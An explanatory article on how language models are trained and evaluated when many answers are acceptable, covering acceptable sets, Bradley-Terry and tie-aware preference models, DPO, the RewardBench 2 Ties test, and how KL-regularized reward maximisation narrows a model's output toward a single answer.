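# Training and evaluating AI when many answers are acceptable

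## When does a task have more than one acceptable answer?

Developers train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by having people or programs mark their answers as right or wrong, or as better or worse than other answers. These marks are easy to interpret when a question has one correct answer, but many requests have more. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones, and nothing in the request makes red a better reply than green. The example comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, a test suite for automatic graders whose Ties section checks whether a grader treats equally correct answers alike.

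The acceptable set of a task is the collection of all answers that would be good enough for it. A ranking is an order of answers from better to worse, with no line between acceptable and unacceptable. A single best answer is the top of a ranking with everything below it thrown away. Suppose five people reply to the rainbow question with red, green, violet, brown and pink. Three replies are acceptable and two are not, and a developer could store the result in any of these forms:

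| Form | Record of the five replies |
|---|---|
| Acceptable set | In: red, green, violet. Out: brown, pink |
| Ranking | red, violet, green, pink, brown |
| Single best answer | red |

Only the set shows exactly which of the five replies are acceptable. Whoever made the ranking had to put red, violet and green in some order, though the task gave no grounds for any order, and twelve different rankings keep these three rainbow colours above the other two replies. A reader who has only the ranking also cannot tell whether the acceptable answers end after the first reply, the third or the fifth. The single best answer does not distinguish green, which is acceptable, from brown, which is not.

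For a question x and an answer y, the function r(x, y) equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is not. The acceptable set is every y for which r(x, y) = 1. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, where "correct" means that the answer would earn full credit, not just that it is logically true. The set can be enormous. For a mathematical olympiad problem, it holds every complete solution text, including those that differ only in spacing or punctuation, though a contestant needs to write only one.

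Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A policy's accuracy on a question is the total probability it gives to the acceptable answers. So a policy that always replies "red" and one that spreads its replies evenly over the seven colours are both perfectly accurate.

### Four reasons for several answers

In some tasks, the acceptable answers are interchangeable, so a trainer or tester can accept any of them. Naming a colour of the rainbow is one such task. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of methods for measuring a model's confidence, gives the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. Most programming tasks are also of this kind, since many different programs do the same job.

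When a question has several acceptable answers, a model's varied replies can be mistaken for uncertainty. Several common confidence measures are based on asking a model the same question many times and treating disagreement among the replies as a sign of ignorance, so a model that can name forty desert animals may be rated as unsure when asked for one. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 confidence measures on five models, using 539 questions. Each question was rewritten into two matched versions, one with a single correct answer and one with several. The measures were scored on how well they separated good replies from bad, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All 16 did worse on the version with several answers. Semantic entropy, which groups replies by meaning before measuring their spread, dropped from 0.589 to 0.429.

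"Who was the president?" also has many correct answers, but the person asking wanted one of them and left out the year, so the natural response is to ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), the source of this example, tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models caught well over half of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Newer models may behave differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), discussed below, deals with a different problem, in which no missing detail would settle the matter.

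There are at least two ways to score answers to an ambiguous question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, ask whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues count a reply as correct if it is right under at least one reasonable reading, so both answers pass. *Why Don't You Know?* uses questions that lack a key detail and counts any definite answer as wrong, even a lucky guess, because the model should have asked for the detail. Guerdan and colleagues restrict their rule to tasks where the model must pick from given options and cannot ask questions. The stricter rule suits conversation, where the model can ask what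 the person means and an answer to a different reading doesn't help them. For example, "Lincoln" is no use to someone who asks who was president and means in 1984.

A developer who sees a model give scattered answers therefore needs to know whether the question is ambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) suggests drawing ten answers, rewriting the question so that it is clear, and drawing ten more. If the second set varies much less, ambiguity was probably the cause. Scattered answers alone are weak evidence of ambiguity, because ambiguity is a property of the task. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can also be uncertain about a perfectly clear question that is too hard for it. In that case the task may have only one correct answer, and the model should look it up or decline to answer.

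Wu and Bodhwani use the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets to show what happens when people with different values disagree. One resident wants a broad expansion, another wants exemptions and a third wants no change, though all three understand the question. Using terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways a model might respond. It can present the range of views that people reasonably hold (Overton pluralism). It can follow a perspective the user has stated, such as priority for people with limited mobility (steerable pluralism). Or its answers over many conversations can match the distribution of opinion in some population (distributional pluralism).

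Accepting any reasonable answer works for a question about rainbow colours but badly for one about political opinions, because a model could give everyone the same opinion and earn full marks. Checking whether a model's answers match the overall share of people who hold each opinion can miss errors about particular groups. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall 50%. The developer therefore has to decide whose views count before any score is very informative.

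Taste produces the same kind of disagreement on a smaller scale. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections in which several people had judged the same pair of model answers. Not counting mild differences, the judges disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In samples the researchers read by hand, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, an unclear prompt in about a fifth, and plain errors in 14% and 24%. One disagreement can have several causes, and they interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into the data, the task design and the people judging, and notes that readers from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous wording differently, as appears to have happened in the Cheesehead case.

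A photograph of a rash can also leave a doctor with several answers, but only one is true. Dermatologists handle this with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they see. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of doubt in such lists. The doctors may be careless or inexperienced, or the image may not contain enough information for anyone. More or better doctors help only with the first problem. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that image-recognition systems consistently got wrong. On Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, dermatologists' agreement with the official labels was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on these.

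Treating a patient's possible diagnoses as interchangeable would be dangerous when one is harmless and another is cancer. It is more sensible to keep every candidate, assign each a probability, and gather more evidence. Evaluating a model against a single label per item can make it look either worse or better than it is. In a simulation, Guerdan and colleagues found that it made a model look worse, because correct answers counted as mistakes. Stutz and colleagues found that in dermatology it made the systems look better, because the evaluation treated an uncertain label as the truth.

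### How common such tasks are

The largest count of such requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, who needed real questions with many valid answers to study repetition in model output. They started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept 37,426 requests to GPT-4 models that were in English, free of toxic content and between 15 and 200 characters long. GPT-4o then judged whether each request sought meaningful information, whether it was a greeting or a question about the chatbot itself, and whether it allowed more than one answer. The resulting collection, INFINITY-CHAT, had 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones, a ratio of about three to one.

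The researchers also had people check a sample of 100 requests that GPT-4o had labelled open-ended, with three judges for each. A majority agreed with the label for 89 of them. In about 35% of the individual ratings, the judge thought that more than 20 different answers would be reasonable, and in 19%, fewer than three. The check did not cover requests labelled closed, and GPT-4o seems to have used that label too often. One example of a request labelled closed is to write an email to Kathy that thanks her for a quick reply and confirms that her invoice has arrived, which could be done in hundreds of ways. So probably more than three quarters of requests of this sort have more than one acceptable answer, though the length limit excluded long documents and most serious programming work.

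The same data give a rough idea of which reasons are most common. GPT-4o put 58% of the open-ended requests under creative content, such as poems, jokes and slogans, but only 2.3% under value-laden questions and 2.5% under controversial ones. Ambiguity is harder to measure from these data because GPT-4o also rewrote unclear requests as it sorted them. It may be far more common in factual questions. Su and Cardie cite a finding from AmbigQA that over half of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard collection of search queries, were underspecified.

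### How models learn from answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The resulting network does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the network may well continue a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what tends to follow in the training text.

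Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies, to make those replies more probable. The usual penalty for each example is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving the demonstrated reply y to the request x. If the demonstration for the rainbow question is "green", training raises the probability of "green", but the example doesn't indicate whether "red" is also acceptable.

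Next, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. In one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues studied, four people judged each pair and could declare a tie. In the other, three to five people scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. A forced-choice rule makes the rater pick exactly one answer, even between red and green. The five sample replies make ten pairs. Six pair a rainbow colour with brown or pink. In the other four, acceptability gives no reason to prefer either answer.

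A reward model turns these judgements into numbers. It is a model trained on human or machine judgements to give an answer a numerical score. The standard recipe, which Malik and colleagues also follow, is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

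In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. When the grader is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes methods that train the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

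The grader can also be a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer. Software tests are the usual example. The developers in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used a verifier because a program could check every training request without ambiguity, which avoided the noise of a learned score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model for open-ended quality because no such check exists for it. A rubric falls between a verifier and a reward model. Developers split quality into explicit criteria, have a model judge each one, and combine the results into a single number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

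When a task has several acceptable answers, the choice of grader affects whether they all earn the same reward. A verifier for the rainbow question could check answers against a list of seven colours and reward each colour equally. A reward model gives each colour its own score, which ranks the colours even if nobody intended a ranking. However, verifiers are easiest to build for mathematics and code, while most of the open-ended requests in INFINITY-CHAT ask for writing.

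Researchers usually test models on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The common rule is to count how often the model's answer matches a single reference answer, called the gold label. Another is to count how often the model gives any acceptable answer. If seven colours are acceptable and the gold label is "red", a model that chooses each colour equally often scores about 14% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

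## What does preference training learn from two equally good answers?

A reward model never learns directly that red and green are both fine. It learns from records of which answer a rater chose, and the Bradley-Terry formula connects those records to scores. Write r(A) for the score of answer A, and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula then becomes

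P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

In training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, which Malik and colleagues write as

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

When the two answers have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and to 0.007 when it leads by five, but it never reaches zero. So training on a single record of red beating green pushes the two scores further apart, however wide the gap already is.

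### Why comparisons set no threshold

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model gives red 3 points, green 3 and brown 1. Adding 100 to all three doesn't change the differences, so the predicted choices and the penalties stay the same. This holds even if a developer adds a different constant for each prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt.

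Suppose a model writes two emails for each of two requests. For the first request, one email is excellent and the other is good. For the second, one is useless and the other is even worse. If three quarters of raters pick the better email each time, Bradley-Terry fits the same score gap to both pairs. The records are identical, so no method that uses only these records can tell that both emails are acceptable in the first case and neither is in the second, even if more raters make the same comparisons.

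Statisticians usually set the zero point by convention. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives two options, making the scores sum to zero or setting one of them to zero. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also centres the scores around zero. When scores are centred, zero marks the average of whatever the raters compared, which may all be excellent or all be terrible.

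In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants don't vary quite that freely, and a developer may notice that answers above a certain score are usually fine. But to notice this, the developer has to judge whether some answers are acceptable, and the comparisons don't contain that information. The cut-off also won't carry over to another reward model. Malik and colleagues compared ranks instead of raw scores when they studied several reward models together, because the models can have very different score ranges.

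Ratings of single answers can supply the missing reference point. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of paintings, combines comparisons with ratings from 1 to 5. Its fitting method subtracts three from each painting's median rating and penalizes the painting's score for straying from the result. A score of zero therefore corresponds roughly to the middle of the rating scale, but someone still has to decide which rating is good enough.

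### Four raters and a forced choice

Suppose four raters must choose between "red" and "green", with no option to call a tie, and three of them happen to pick red. If d is red's lead in score, the total penalty is

3 log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d)).

The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 3/4, which gives d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The fitted model predicts that 75% of future raters will choose red, though the true figure is 50% because the two answers are interchangeable.

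Such a split is not unusual. If four raters each in effect choose at random, they split 3 to 1, either way, 50% of the time, divide evenly 37.5% of the time, and all agree 12.5% of the time. Unanimity is the worst case because the penalty keeps falling as the gap d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Only outside limits, such as a short training run, stop the scores from drifting apart. A developer who records only the majority's choice creates the same problem by treating every 3-to-1 split as unanimous.

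As votes accumulate, the chance gap between two equal answers shrinks. For n votes, the typical error in the fitted gap is roughly 2/√n, which is 0.2 for a hundred votes and 0.02 for ten thousand. Nobody collects ten thousand votes on red versus green, so the averaging has to happen across prompts, which is possible because the same network scores all of them. If raters happen to favour red on one prompt, green on the next and blue on a third, no general rule about colours fits the records, and the network does best by scoring the colours about equally.

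This only works if the network learns general patterns and the raters' errors are unrelated to anything it can detect in the answers. A large network can also memorise that red won on one particular prompt, and that chance result then stays in its scores. Some causes of rater disagreement, such as a liking for long answers, recur from prompt to prompt. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the fitted lead for length is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With a hundred comparisons, that lead is no bigger than the typical error, but with ten thousand it is ten times as big. More data therefore averages out chance results without removing the preference for longer answers, which is only estimated more precisely.

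### The tilt towards lists and long answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such tilts using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or resemblance to a list. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair had been rewritten. In one of the paper's illustrations, an answer about the benefits of exercise mentions heart health, stronger bones and better mood, once in a sentence and once as a numbered list. Most people who wanted the facts would accept either.

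The researchers tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges on five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness). These preference models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all five features, the models went against the human majority 39.4% of the time.

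The reward models' preference for lists seems to come largely from people. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data that all four reward models had learned from. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If the answers had differed only in structure, that rate would correspond to a lead of about 0.64 points for structure under Bradley-Terry. But they also differed in other ways, so annotators may have chosen some of the structured answers for their content.

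Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, and it scored higher than the other answer 89.5% of the time. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that training exaggerated the annotators' preference. The second figure counts a lead of any size, so a steady lead of 0.01 points would give 100%, just as a steady lead of 0.64 would. However, a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer also ignores the size of the lead, so it can turn raters' mild preference between two acceptable formats into something close to a fixed rule.

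Human taste only partly explains the models' choices. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The chatbot judges picked the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Selecting data carefully may also help. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* reports that plain Bradley-Terry models trained on 26 million selected pairs got the best results on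 seven reward-model benchmarks, which tested resistance to stylistic biases among other abilities.

Another approach is to estimate the bias separately. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking systems from the verdicts of AI judges, adds terms for answer length, position and model family to the score difference. If a judge favours long answers, the length term can account for that preference, so that a system doesn't get undeserved credit for writing at length. But some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and comparisons alone don't show how much of the length effect is due to this.

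### Training without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the recorded choices and treats its own probabilities as scores. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage, and β is a number that the developer chooses. An answer's score rises as training makes it more probable than it was under the reference model. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO then applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to the difference:

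loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

So DPO has no threshold for acceptability either. It compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began, and both answers may be acceptable.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) work out what DPO would do if it fitted the raters' preferences perfectly. If a share γ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the ideal policy multiplies the starting ratio of A's probability to B's by (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β). For two equal answers, γ is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. But if the recorded votes happen to split 3 to 1 and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 3^10, or about 59,000. Real training may stop far short of that, but a chance split in the votes can still have a large effect on what a model writes.

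Developers often avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and that the Qwen2 team kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Some evidence supports this practice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 84 policies trained on different selections of pairs and found that pairs with a small score difference worked poorly. The best results usually came from pairing an answer scored two standard deviations above the mean with another scored two below it. Even the poor selections did not make a model worse than it had been before DPO.

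Information about ties can also disappear earlier, during rating. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale whose middle option is a tie with an eight-point scale that forces raters to lean one way, which was used for early versions of Claude. He adds that almost everyone reduces the ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer before training, whatever the scale.

### Models that allow a tie

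Bradley-Terry can represent a tie in a crude way. If a developer counts each tie as half a win for both answers, the penalty is lowest when their scores are equal. But the formula still predicts a winner every time. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it with a third outcome, and Davidson did the same in 1970 by a different route. Write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)). In the Rao-Kupper model,

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

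P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa)).

Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, ln ν. In the Davidson model,

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)).

Davidson's model keeps the odds of A winning against B winning at a to b, as in Bradley-Terry, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Ties are impossible when ν = 1 in Rao-Kupper and when ν = 0 in Davidson, and both models then reduce to Bradley-Terry. The table uses Chen and colleagues' settings, under which two equally good answers tie half the time.

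| Lead of the better answer | Bradley-Terry: wins | Rao-Kupper (ν = 3): wins / ties | Davidson (ν = 1): wins / ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% |
| 2 points | 88% | 71% / 25% | 53% / 39% |
| 4 points | 98% | 95% / 5% | 78% / 21% |

The models also differ in what they learn from ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's as a gated model, in which one part determines whether there is a winner and another determines who it is. Suppose 100 raters compare red with green, and 96 call it a tie, three choose red and one chooses green. Fitted to this pair alone, Davidson's model gives red a lead of ln 3 (about 1.10), the same as it would without the 96 ties. The Rao-Kupper model gives red a lead of 0.56. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025), which applies these models to players'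 ratings, reasonably objects to this feature of Davidson's model, because 96 ties are good evidence that two answers are close. Fixing ν in advance removes most of the problem. With ν = 1, Davidson's model gives red a lead of only 0.08.

In both versions, ν controls how often raters call a close pair a tie. Two useless answers can tie as easily as two excellent ones, so ν doesn't set a threshold for what counts as an acceptable answer.

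Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with each of these models inside DPO. Training still pushes the scores apart when a pair has a winner, but it pulls them together when the pair is tied. Two of their three tasks were translating Chinese and French into English. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The third task was summarisation with a smaller model. For each prompt, the tied pair was the one with the smallest gap under an ordinary DPO model.

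When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and marked the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, performance dropped on all three tasks. This supports the usual practice of discarding ties when training with ordinary DPO. The two versions of DPO that allowed ties trained on the same pairs and performed about as well as ordinary DPO did on clear pairs alone. Their models also stayed closer to the reference model.

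Ordinary DPO, trained without ties, did not learn to score equally good translations equally. On new tied Chinese-English pairs, with β at 0.1, its average score gap was 0.7, close to the ideal of zero, but the standard deviation was 13.2. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 13 points means odds of more than 400,000 to 1. The errors averaged out over the collection, but on individual pairs the model often assigned a near-certain probability that one of two equally good translations was better. With the Rao-Kupper version, the average gap was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3.

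The Rao-Kupper version of DPO recognised more ties than ordinary DPO but fewer clear pairs. Under the Rao-Kupper rule for sorting pairs into wins and ties, it recognised 71.7% of the ties and 74.5% of the clear pairs, compared with 33.1% and 87.1% for ordinary DPO. An automatic measure or another model, rather than a human rater, decided which pairs counted as tied in these experiments. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which built ties into a reward model instead, reports benefits but also lacked human-labelled data with ties, because such data is expensive and slow to collect.

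Much of the later work with these models ranks whole systems, where the treatment of ties may matter less. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, analysed its comparisons in 12 ways, including Davidson, Rao-Kupper and half credit for each tie, and got the same order of systems every time. A ranking of systems pools hundreds of comparisons, so arbitrary verdicts on single pairs may cancel out, but this does not protect a policy in training from an arbitrary verdict on an individual prompt.

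### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed the Ties section of RewardBench 2 to catch arbitrary preferences of this kind in reward models. They wrote its 102 prompts with some help from AI models. In the other five sections, a reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones. Each Ties prompt has several right answers as well as wrong ones, and the section's score combines two checks. Every right answer must outscore every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

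Suppose a reward model gives red 9 points, violet 6, green 3, brown 2 and pink 1. It passes the first check, because all three rainbow colours score higher than the other two. It fails the second, because the right answers are spread over 6 points while only 1 point separates green from brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain far more reward by switching from green to red, which is no improvement, than from brown to green. The model would pass both checks if it gave the right answers 5, 4.6 and 4.2 points and the wrong ones 1 and 0.4.

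Both checks compare scores within a single prompt, so a reward model can pass without having any fixed threshold.

The results below come from Malik and colleagues' 2025 table. The overall score is the plain average of the six sections, so Ties makes up one sixth of it.

| Reward model or AI judge | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 90.1 |
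| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best overall score is more than nine points behind the table's top scorer on Ties. Two systems with nearly the same overall score, around 76, differ by about 21 points on Ties. A developer who chose a reward model by its overall score could therefore easily end up with one that scores some equally good answers much higher than others.

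Plain Bradley-Terry training can still do well here. Malik and colleagues used it, with ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers, to train the 70-billion-parameter model that scored 88.3. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same two collections of preferences, scored 76.4. The effect of the data varied by model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 after training on one collection, 56.0 after the other and 87.6 after both, while combining them raised a Tulu model's score by only a few points. For simple questions with short, obviously interchangeable answers, much of the noise from forced choices therefore seems to average out in a capable enough model.

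Very small models do badly. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a standard reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 5.5 on Ties and 22.4 overall, and one with 1.7 billion scored 6.1 and 28.7. The Ties scores are so low partly because the scoring rule is hard to satisfy by guessing. Guessing gives 25% when one answer in four is right, but a random order of the five rainbow replies puts all three right answers on top only 10% of the time.

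Repeated training on the same data had mixed effects. With a moderate learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network, Malik and colleagues found that one model's Ties score rose from 51.7 after one pass over the data to 58.2 after three. With a learning rate almost seven times higher, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1. Memorising incidental details of individual pairs would cause such a fall, but the overall score fell too, so general damage from overtraining may be the better explanation.

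An undated entry in a Stanford database covers 188 models on the test suite of Malik and colleagues and lists the suite as not yet saturated, meaning scores can still improve. Ties figures from different papers are not always comparable. *VERA* (2026), for example, has its judges pick an answer and ignores the size of the score gaps, and it warns against comparing its Ties results with the published ones.

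Malik and colleagues also checked whether scores on their test predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The overall score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, but the Ties score correlated less strongly. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to the benchmarks, none of which directly tests the skill Ties measures. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a policy trained with a reward model that scores high on Ties would keep using all seven colours.

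## Does rewarding one winner narrow what a model says?

A reward model that scores red slightly above green does no damage until a developer trains a policy on its scores. A policy that only maximises its average reward should always answer "red", even if red leads by a thousandth of a point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this kind of collapse is unavoidable when reward is the only goal. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

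average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. It is zero when the two match, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### What the best policy looks like

Suppose training has found the policy with the highest possible total. Shifting a little probability from green to red then can't improve it. The shift gains r(red) − β log(π(red) / π_ref(red)) and loses the same expression for green, so the expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

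π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z(x):

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out which answers remain likely after perfect training. Two answers with equal scores keep their starting odds. If one scores higher, training multiplies its odds over the other by the exponential of the score gap divided by β, so a small gap can produce very large odds.

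With β at 0.1, a 3-to-1 split between red and green becomes odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. This is the same result as for DPO, because the two methods share an optimum. A 60–40 split becomes odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The table assumes that the starting model gave both answers equally often.

| Raters' split | Lead in score | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
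| 50–50 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 75–25 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it gives the majority's choice almost every time, even when the preference is mild. If the starting model used all seven rainbow colours equally and raters preferred red 60–40 over each of the others, red would go from 14% of replies to 91%. That is a poor result even if the 60–40 split reflects a real difference in taste, because two in five raters preferred the other colour.

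The starting odds matter too. Suppose the starting model produces "red" nine times as often as "indigo", but raters prefer indigo 60–40. At β = 0.5, red still leads by 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, indigo leads by about 6 to 1. The penalty determines how far the raters' preference can shift the starting odds, but it doesn't protect variety as such.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a user is unlikely ever to see an answer with a probability of one in 59,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems more accurate in saying that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only works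 against it.

The figures in the table are idealised because they require the reward model to fit the votes on this one pair exactly and training to reach the optimum. A real network can average out chance splits across prompts, though not a recurring preference, such as one for long answers, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β, at which a lead of just 0.1 points would produce odds above 10^43 to 1. No real training run gets anywhere near that, so the formula predicts the direction of the pressure better than its size.

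A verifier that gives every correct answer the same reward avoids this amplification, but it doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones. If the starting model produces "red" sixty times as often as "indigo", so does the ideal policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, and change the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold end up equally probable. Some developers drop the penalty when they train with a verifier. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't correct the policy if it drifts towards a single answer.

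### Do raters prefer familiar text?

If raters' preferences split by chance, one company's model would favour red and another's green, but a taste that most raters share would push every model the same way. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people have such a taste, which they call typicality bias. People tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and judge text to be more truthful when it is easy to read.

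To measure typicality, they use the probability that a pretrained model gives a text. The reward then becomes

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

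Only the first factor varies among equally useful answers. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

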